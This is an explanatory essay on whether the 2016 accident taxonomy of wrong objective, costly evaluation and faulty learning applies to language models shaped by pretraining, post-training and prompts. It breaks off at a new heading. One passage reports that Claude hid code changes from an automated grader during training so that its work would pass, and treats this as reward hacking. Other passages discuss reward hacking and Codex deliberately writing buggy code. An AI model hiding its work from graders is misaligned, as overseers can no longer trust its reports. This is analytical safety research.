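# Do accident taxonomies built around an objective fit language models shaped by pretraining and prompts?

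## What are the three roots of machine-learning accidents, and what do they assume?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data and feedback, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. AI safety researchers call it an accident when a machine-learning system does something harmful that its builders did not intend. The term excludes misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to do harm.

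Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, traced accidents to three roots: a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, and a faulty learning process. All three refer to an objective. For a typical system of 2016, such as a program that learned to play a video game or label photographs, the objective was easy to identify: the game score, or the share of labels the program got right. The objective is harder to identify for the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them with examples and rewards, and then give them instructions in ordinary language, and each step affects what the model does. The three roots can classify such a model's failures only if one can say what its objective is.

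### What counts as an accident

An objective function is the quantity that training or planning pushes a system to maximise or minimise. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward, so the objective is the reward the system collects. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and the objective is a measure of how far its own answers are from those.

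Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. In their fuller definition, a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system used for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition compares the results with what the designer had in mind, which may differ from what the designer wrote down. A system can therefore follow its written objective exactly and still have an accident.

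"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats accidents separately from security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, and abuse, where an adversary controls the system. It also sets aside privacy, fairness and economic effects. It sorts accidents "according to where in the process things went wrong" and illustrates each kind with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

### The three roots, and a test for each

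The designer may write a **wrong objective**, one that causes harm when maximized. Amodei and colleagues put negative side effects and reward hacking in this category.

Side effects come from an objective that covers one aspect of the environment and gives no weight to the rest. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but an office holds too many breakable things to list. If the designer instead penalizes any change from the room's starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make.

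Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new messes. A designer might reward the robot for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes together with clean floors, and the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this last pattern Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Real cases of reward hacking existed well before 2016. In one, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

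"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists several sources of reward hacking, one of which turned out to matter a great deal for language models. Some rewards depend on abstract ideas, such as whether a conceptual goal has been reached, and designers may need a neural network to learn such a reward from data. The learned reward can be absurdly high for some unusual inputs, and a strong optimiser may find them.

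"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that maximising a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". An accident therefore has this root if the harm would remain when a learner with unlimited data pursued the designer's exact objective without mistakes. The robot would still break the vase and pour the bleach down the drain, since better learning only makes it better at both.

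**The objective may take too much work to evaluate often.** Suppose the designer wants the robot's work to satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can inspect the office that thoroughly for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether the floor shows any dirt. Similarly, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. It can ask people in the office whether they have lost something, but it cannot ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight, and they attribute the resulting harm to "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

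They propose studying it with a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a fraction of episodes (10% in the simplest experiment they suggest) but is evaluated on all of them. The agent has to work out which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and when those signals stop being reliable.

The paper gives no criterion for this root as clear as its phrase about infinite data, but its description implies one. An accident belongs here if the harm would disappear if the system could check every case against the true objective. For example, a robot that could ask about each object would not throw away the phone.

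In **faulty learning**, the objective is right, but the system does harm because it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or because the model was too simple to represent what it needed to. The two problems under this root are safe exploration and distribution shift.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to experiment, and some experiments are dangerous. The cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distribution shift occurs when a system in use receives inputs unlike those in its training data. A robot trained in offices may be dangerous on a factory floor, and one that has never seen a pet may try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the distribution in use. They want a system that moves from $p_0$ to $p^*$ to perform well often and to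 recognise when it is performing badly.

Statisticians can correct for some shifts. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer $y$ to any given input $x$ stays the same, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, they can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and learn as though the data came from the new setting. When the two settings are far apart, the variance of the estimate can grow without limit, which makes the correction useless. The assumption that the right answers stay the same also can't be tested. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies this as a safety problem, because a system that relies on the assumption when it is false can fail silently.

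The test for this root also comes from their wording, which says the system would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs". An accident belongs here if the harm would disappear once the system had a true picture of its situation and of what its actions will do, with its objective unchanged. For example, a robot that knew water is dangerous near electrical sockets would keep its wet mop away from them.

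The tests need some care even with the robot. "Infinite data" has to mean data from every place where the robot will work. Unlimited experience of offices would leave it just as dangerous in a factory, and someone who counted that experience as infinite data would wrongly blame the reward. The root of an event can also depend on what one takes the objective to be. Suppose a robot sweeps a mess under the rug and collects its reward because no dirt is visible. If the objective is "no visible dirt", a perfect learner would do the same, so the objective is wrong. If the objective is the user's verdict after careful inspection, and visible dirt is a proxy for it, the harm vanishes once the user inspects every time, so the root is that the objective is hard to evaluate often. Amodei and colleagues connect these two roots, writing that the gap between easily measured signals and what matters makes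 both side effects and reward hacking worse.

This ambiguity matters little for the robot. Both descriptions are available, the designer can say which one was meant, and either one points to something an engineer could fix.

### What the tests presuppose

Some notation that is not in the 2016 paper makes the assumptions easier to see. Let $U$ be what the designer wants, $J$ the objective that training maximises, and $\pi$ the behaviour that training produces. With a wrong objective, the behaviour that maximises $J$ does badly on $U$. With costly evaluation, $J$ agrees with $U$ on the cases somebody checked and differs from it elsewhere. With faulty learning, the behaviour that maximises $J$ would be fine, but $\pi$ is a different behaviour.

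All of this assumes that a designer wrote an objective, $J$, and can point to it. The test for a wrong objective holds $J$ fixed and idealises everything else, so it can't be applied if there is no $J$ or if several things could count as $J$.

The taxonomy also requires some way to evaluate $U$, even if it is slow or expensive. To test whether an accident comes from costly evaluation, we imagine that the system could consult the true objective without limit. This makes sense if a user could in principle spend three hours inspecting an office, but much less sense if no procedure could settle whether the behaviour was right.

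The third and most demanding assumption is that the learner's behaviour $\pi$ comes from pursuing $J$. Perfect beliefs correct an agent's behaviour only if the agent uses them to pursue its objective. If a system does something simply because its training data contained many examples of it, better information about the consequences may not change what it does. The first test depends on the same assumption, since its perfect learner is by definition one that has found the maximum of $J$.

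The office robot satisfies all three conditions, and an image classifier comes close enough. Amodei and colleagues confined their discussion to reinforcement-learning agents and supervised systems "for concreteness", but they expected similar issues in other kinds of system. They worried most about autonomous agents in complicated environments, and thought systems that only output recommendations to people had relatively limited potential to cause harm. They mention a language model once, when discussing distribution shift, as a system that could produce offensive text while being confident that the text is unproblematic. Five years later, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) extended the idea of misspecification to systems that act through language. It names the training data, the training process and the behaviour outside the training distribution as things that a designer can get wrong,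 but does not list the objective separately.

### How developers make an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that public knowledge of how companies make their most advanced models is limited. But the broad sequence of stages is well known, and a few developers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so those models are a useful worked example.

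**Pretraining** comes first. Developers collect text from across the internet and other sources, filter it, remove duplicates, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as

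$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a text from the corpus $\mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}$, $x_t$ for its $t$-th token, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before that one. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of one half scores about −0.7 on it. A model that gave it one chance in a hundred scores about −4.6. Engineers usually reverse the sign and speak of a loss that training minimises. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or harm.

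The Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a commercial model released in July 2026, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in its training corpus, including some from later stages.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions if the text so far looks like an exam paper. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that a base model also tends to reproduce the patterns in its corpus, including harmful and biased speech. A model's pretraining prior is what it would predict to come next based on pretraining alone, and the model tends to fall back on this prior where later training gave no guidance. A base model can write in the voice of many different characters, or personas, and the later training stages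 aim for one in particular, which developers call the Assistant.

**Post-training** covers all further changes to the weights, made by training on example dialogues, on human or AI feedback, and on tasks with checkable results. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, distinguishes these methods by what they teach. Example dialogues teach form, preference training teaches taste by using a learned model to score outputs, and training on checkable tasks teaches judgement by using a computer program to score them.

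In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example dialogues, each a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$, and train the model to produce the responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* writes this objective as the sum of $\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the tokens $y_t$ of a response, averaged over all prompt-response pairs.

This is the pretraining formula, except that the sum runs over only the response and the corpus consists of exchanges that developers selected. Training still scores the model on how well it predicts the next token. Because the form of the objective stays the same, a developer who wants different behaviour from this stage has to change the examples.

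Feedback training does introduce a new objective. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* suits judgements that people make easily and cannot put into a formula, such as which of two answers is more helpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model, fresh from its example dialogues, writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), training maximises the expected reward

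$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}_q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[r(o)\right]$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $o$ is an output that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces in reply, and $r(o)$ is its reward.

In practice developers usually subtract a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the version that existed before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score highly with the reward model. It also makes it harder to speak of a single objective, because training now partly maximises resemblance to an earlier model that got its habits from predicting text.

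The reward also changes over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes feedback training in production as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, safety policies and reward models. The scores depend on people. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

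Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the learned judge with a rule. A program compares the model's answer with a reference answer, or runs tests on the code the model wrote, and assigns a reward based on the result. Developers use this method mostly for mathematics, programming and other work where a machine can verify the result. They also use it to train "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI states that it trains its reasoning models to reason through reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

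The division of effort between pretraining and post-training varies, and most companies do not publish it. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors. These figures measure computing time, and a short stage can still change behaviour a great deal. The border between the stages is also not sharp. Between the main pretraining run and post-training, the Olmo developers added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They also made a separate set of models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example dialogues.

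After this the weights stay fixed until the developers update the model, but the **system prompt** can also have a large effect on its behaviour. This is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator usually adds before a conversation starts, and the model receives it along with everything the user types. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time without added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt tells it to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. The comparison is between two products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that instruction, but both use the same model, and the system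 prompt is the obvious explanation for the difference.

Text in **the conversation** can also change what a model does without changing its weights, an effect researchers call in-context learning. A user can show the model three examples of an unusual format and get a fourth in the same format. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this ability to learn from instructions makes language models versatile and also explains why adversarial prompts can still draw unsafe behaviour from them after safety training. Agents are models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The prompt matters even more for them, because users often set the agent's goal in the prompt, in ordinary words.

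### Three candidates for the objective

An assistant made in this way has at least three things that one could call its objective.

One candidate for the objective is the text-prediction loss. Pretraining minimises it, training on example dialogues uses the same formula on different data, and together they take up most of the training time for a model like Olmo 3. The loss is an objective in the strict sense of a quantity that training reduces. It is also very easy to evaluate, since the text always contains the next word. But hardly any developer of an assistant wants text prediction for its own sake.

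Another is the post-training reward. It comes closest to the kind of objective described in the 2016 paper, because it is a number that designers chose to get the behaviour they wanted. But it combines a learned model of people's comparisons, a collection of checking programs and a penalty for straying from an earlier model, and developers revise it as they go. It also operates only during training, so a deployed assistant ordinarily receives no reward for its answers.

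The remaining candidate is the goal stated in the prompt, such as "book me a flight under 400 euros" or "answer only questions about our products". No training step maximised that particular goal, and it may change with the next conversation, but it is the goal users have in mind when they complain that the assistant did the wrong thing. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn of accidents that arise "from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions". Misspecified instructions resemble a wrong objective and misinterpreted ones resemble faulty learning, with an instruction replacing the reward function of the 2016 scheme.

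Developers' statements of purpose do not settle which candidate for $J$ to use. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Opus 5 aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's "constitution", a plain-language document. In the shorthand above, the constitution states $U$, what the designer wants. The loss, the reward and the prompt are all candidates for $J$, and a root test can give a different answer for each.

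A case from training shows how far the answers can diverge. Anthropic reports that during some training exercises it saw Claude hide changes to code from the automated system that graded the work, so that the work would pass. Take the reward as the objective, and this is reward hacking. The grader paid for work that passed, a perfect learner with unlimited data would go on hiding changes for as long as that paid, and the root is a wrong objective. (Someone who regards the grader as a cheap substitute for an engineer reading every line would choose costly evaluation, as with the mess under the rug.)

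If the objective is instead the goal in the prompt, and the prompt asked for a working fix to a bug, then the objective was not wrong. A system that pursued it with perfect beliefs would have had no reason to conceal anything. That leaves faulty learning as the explanation, but a model that can hide its changes from a grader does not seem to lack information about code.

If the objective is the text-prediction loss, which root applies depends on the training text. A perfect predictor would continue the session the way similar sessions tend to continue in that text. If programmers in the text often conceal their shortcuts, even a perfect predictor would cause the harm, so the root is a wrong objective. If they seldom do, perfect prediction would mostly remove the harm, so the root is faulty learning.

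## Is predicting text a wrong objective?

If the objective is the text-prediction loss, the reasoning about programmers who conceal their shortcuts applies much more widely. People also write falsehoods and faulty programs, and a perfect predictor would reproduce these too. The first root would then already cover language models. Researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI made versions of this argument between 2021 and 2025, and some ran experiments to support it.

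### The loss is lowest for a copy of the data

Write $p$ for the distribution of text that the corpus comes from, and $\hat{p}$ for the distribution the model assigns. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the standard pretraining loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

which is the pretraining objective $J_{\text{PT}}$ with its sign reversed. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ inside the average splits it in two:

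$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log p(x)\right]}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{\hat{p}(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p})}$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which is never negative and is zero only when $\hat{p} = p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the distribution of the data exactly, including any errors in the text.

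Suppose that, when people in the corpus answer a certain question, 30% of them repeat a myth and 70% give the true answer. If the model gives the myth with probability $q$, its average loss on that question is

$$-0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln(1 - q)$$

At $q = 0.3$ the loss is 0.61, its minimum. A model that gives each answer half the time has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives the true answer 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum, and the loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Training to reduce this loss would push a truthful model back towards repeating the myth.

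Amodei and colleagues' test for a wrong objective is whether it would still cause harm with perfect learning and infinite data. More text from the same sources would leave the myth's share at 30%, and a perfect learner would reproduce that share. The harm would remain, so the objective is wrong by this test. Nobody disputes the mathematics, and the experiments examine whether real models behave as it predicts.

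### Myths

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out two reasons a language model can give a false answer. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, it answered that they may develop arthritis. Many people believe this, so the false answer is a likely continuation of the question. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. Of the three roots, the first mistake comes from faulty learning and the second from a wrong objective.

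The two explanations imply opposite effects of model size. A larger model fits its training text better, so it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more myths. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They judged the models' answers by hand, scoring truth and informativeness separately. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted. A person with internet access gave 94% true answers. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave 58%.

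With an ordinary question-answering prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3 scored as follows.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The share of true answers falls as the models get larger, as the argument predicts. The figures in the last column don't fall, because some of the small models' true answers were uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you get seven years of bad luck.

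Two further tests make the imitation explanation more convincing than the table alone does. In a multiple-choice version, which ruled out vague answers, the larger models again did worse. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. The larger models did better on these controls, so awkward phrasing does not explain their poor scores on the original questions. The researchers discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which lowers that model's score. But a separate family of models that played no part in the selection showed the same decline, so the selection is a smaller concern than it seems.

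Among newer models, the largest from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI did better on the multiple-choice version than somewhat smaller ones from the same developer. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present, and without that training, scores again fell as models grew. DeepMind's Gopher, however, learned by predicting text that its developers had filtered more heavily for high-quality sources. These comparisons are good evidence about how text prediction affects a model, but they include no models after 2022, so they don't show how often a 2026 assistant repeats a myth.

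### Buggy code

Programming offers a cleaner test, because a computer can check whether the output works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public Python code from GitHub. For one experiment, the researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short programming problems, such as a loop that stops one step early. They then gave Codex 158 problems to solve, each preceded by three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong.

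Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned rather than incompetent, meaning that it could do what the user wanted but did not. They inferred that it had the ability because the same model wrote better code after correct examples.

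They considered whether buggy examples might confuse the model because it had rarely seen any, which would be a form of distribution shift. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) accepts their interpretation and classifies the result as "unwanted imitation", because buggy code in the training text tends to be followed by more buggy code. It also points out that larger models wrote more correct code in absolute terms even after buggy examples, though the gap between their performance after buggy and correct examples grew with size.

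The later *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on unfinished programs that already contained a potential bug. The share of programs they completed correctly at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The proposed explanations are that the models ignore a small change and continue with the usual pattern, or that they have seen too few examples of good programmers working around such a flaw. Both would be failures of learning. The task was harder than the one Chen and colleagues set, because the bug was in the program the model had to finish, so the result doesn't overturn theirs. But a buggy completion after a buggy prompt is not enough to identify the root of the failure.

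### Changing the objective, or changing the text

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they trained GPT-3 on human feedback, which produced the InstructGPT models.

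Replacing the objective helped more than making the model bigger, which is what we would expect if the objective was at fault. Human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. On "TruthfulQA", InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

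The experiment doesn't isolate the objective, though. Before using any reward, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model with the ordinary prediction loss on new text, which was dialogues that contractors had written. Chen and colleagues had already got a similar improvement from new text alone. Codex solved 28.8% of their test problems on the first attempt, and 37.7% after further training with the same kind of loss on functions known to be correct.

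The formula shows why the two remedies are hard to tell apart. The lowest loss lies at $\hat{p} = p$, so a perfect predictor's behaviour depends entirely on $p$. A developer can get rid of the 30% myth by replacing the loss or by removing the myth from the text. *Alignment of Language Agents* places the fault in the text. It treats web text full of bias and factual errors as misspecified data, because the text does not reflect what the designer wants the model to predict. It puts a badly written reward function in the same category, since systems also learn from rewards. Chen and colleagues recommended both kinds of remedy. They suggested removing buggy code from the corpus, or labelling code by quality and asking for good code, as well as training on human feedback.

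Anyone who blames the prediction loss has to treat the corpus as part of the objective. This is reasonable, because the loss doesn't favour any behaviour without a corpus. But it means classifying as a wrong objective much of what the 2016 scheme might have put under poorly curated training data.

### Made-up facts

Language models repeat myths from their training corpus, but many of the false statements they produce are not in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of a member of their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and they can do damage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases they had believed were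 real.

That 2023 paper argued that a good predictor of text should hallucinate even under ideal conditions, and Kalai and colleagues extended the argument. They assume a corpus without a single false statement. Then they compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, telling valid statements from invented ones. In this second task, half the statements come from the corpus and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible errors and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. They prove that

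$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies in the second task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one correct one. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the text. Training on the prediction loss makes $\delta$ small, because when $\delta$ is large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

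Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model that has not seen the date can tell true statements about it from false ones little better than chance, and the minimum rate of false output is high. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate should be at least about as large as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

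Kalai and colleagues present this as a consequence of the objective, although the root test gives a different answer. They note that a model with $\hat{p} = p$ would make no errors if the corpus had none, but that matching the corpus exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Infinite data would therefore remove the invented birthdays but not the myth. In the 2016 wording, an invented birthday comes from faulty learning, specifically from too little data.

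The loss still affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. Prediction teaches a model how often writers give a date, but those writers generally knew it. An objective that penalised falsehoods more heavily than silence would produce fewer inventions from the same data. Supplying every missing fact or changing the objective would therefore each prevent this failure, and the root test selects the first, which no engineer can do.

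Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages it. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (November 2025) listed eight of the most widely cited tests, including the programming test SWE-bench, and all eight still used this grading.

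Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is right with probability $c$ then scores $c - 9(1 - c)$ points on average when it answers, which is positive only if $c$ is above 0.9.

A test is not a training objective, but developers tune their models to do well on tests, and rewards for checkable tasks are often pass-or-fail too. If the score is the objective, the first root fits better here than for the invented birthday. Even a perfect learner under right-or-wrong grading would guess at questions that no amount of data could answer, such as what a well-encrypted message says.

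### From a loss to an accident

The robot's reward ranked outcomes in an office, whereas the prediction loss scores the probabilities a model gives to existing text. While a model trains on a fixed corpus, its predictions reach nobody, and it can't lower its loss by changing the world. "Alignment of Language Agents" describes how this could stop being true. If a system's answers influence the events it is asked to predict, training may favour answers that make themselves come true. If a model's output enters later corpora, later models may become more confident in the same claims. A perfect predictor harms nobody until someone uses it to write, and then two more things affect the result.

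One factor is the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities, which doesn't change the loss. An operator who samples at random will get the 30% myth 30% of the time, but one who always takes the most probable answer, as Lin and colleagues did, will never get it. If the myth had a 60% share, always taking the most probable answer would produce it every time.

The other is the prompt. With the same weights, the largest GPT-3 gave 58.1% true answers after a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 20.4% after the ordinary prompt, and 12.5% after one that encouraged falsehood. Much of the 58.1% came from declining to answer. Answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% with the ordinary prompt to 21.4% with the truthful one, but fell to 10.9% with the one that encouraged falsehood. A model that minimized the loss would have a separate distribution of continuations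 for every possible context, and both courteous and vicious continuations would be the right prediction in some of them. The loss does not explain why a given context brings out one character rather than another.

This makes the loss a weaker explanation of any particular accident. Suppose a company's chatbot insults a customer after a thousand polite conversations. The model had the same pretraining in all of them, so pretraining can't explain why this one was different. Removing text prediction from its training would prevent the insult, but would also leave the chatbot unable to write a sentence. The robot's reward, by contrast, does explain its particular accident, because a robot rewarded for using bleach has a reason to pour bleach away and no similar reason to break a vase.

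Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that it still explains why a base model needs correcting at all. Chen and colleagues studied misalignment because they expected it to get worse as models improved, and the widening gap they found fits that expectation. A developer who accepts the diagnosis knows that a larger model and more text of the same kind will not be enough. In the robot's case, too, calling the objective wrong mainly showed that better learning wouldn't help. The diagnosis explains facts like the drop in made-up content from 41% to 21% well, because they concern how often a failure happens across many outputs.

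The reply works for base models and for overall rates of failure, but it is less useful once post-training has changed the model. InstructGPT still made things up in 21% of cases. Some of these inventions may be left over from learning to predict text. Others may arise because the people who compared answers preferred confident ones, or because of something in the particular prompt. Each cause calls for a different repair, and because the prediction loss is equally present in all of them, pointing to it doesn't show which repair is needed.

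## Can a prompt be a wrong objective?

The prompt, unlike the prediction loss, differs from one conversation to the next, so it could explain why one conversation goes wrong when others don't. Suppose the objective $J$ is the goal stated in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. Amodei and colleagues classify side effects and reward hacking as problems of a wrong objective, and both also occur in this setting.

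However, not every failure that involves an instruction comes from a wrong objective. Four faults are possible, and they need different fixes: the writer may leave something out, the writer may ask for the wrong thing, the model may misread a sound instruction, or the model may obey text that nobody meant as an instruction.

### Leaving something out

The robot broke the vase because its reward left the vase out. Amodei and colleagues thought the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Writing such constraints into a reward was an open research problem.

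A language model given its task in words meets some of these constraints without being told to, because it learned from text by people who take them for granted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for a job, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

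The models did better on requirements about format (70.7%) than on requirements that apply under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. These conditional requirements are most like the vase, since they matter in situations the writer may not have pictured. An assistant that plans a week in China without mentioning a visa could leave the traveller stuck at the border.

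A different prompt or a newer version of the model could also change what the models filled in. After one update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, a requirement it had often met without being asked. Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial solution, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as Yang and colleagues added more of them.

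Omissions from a prompt are harder to classify than omissions from a reward. A reward function gives a definite value to every outcome, including outcomes its designer never considered, but the objective a prompt sets depends on how the prompt is interpreted. If the objective is the literal wording, the travel assistant followed it perfectly, and the objective was wrong. If the objective is what a sensible person would take the wording to mean, the assistant should have mentioned the visa, and it failed to because of faulty learning. People who ask for a travel plan want the sensible reading. So an omission that would make a reward function wrong will often count as a failure of learning when it occurs in a prompt.

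### Following the letter of the task

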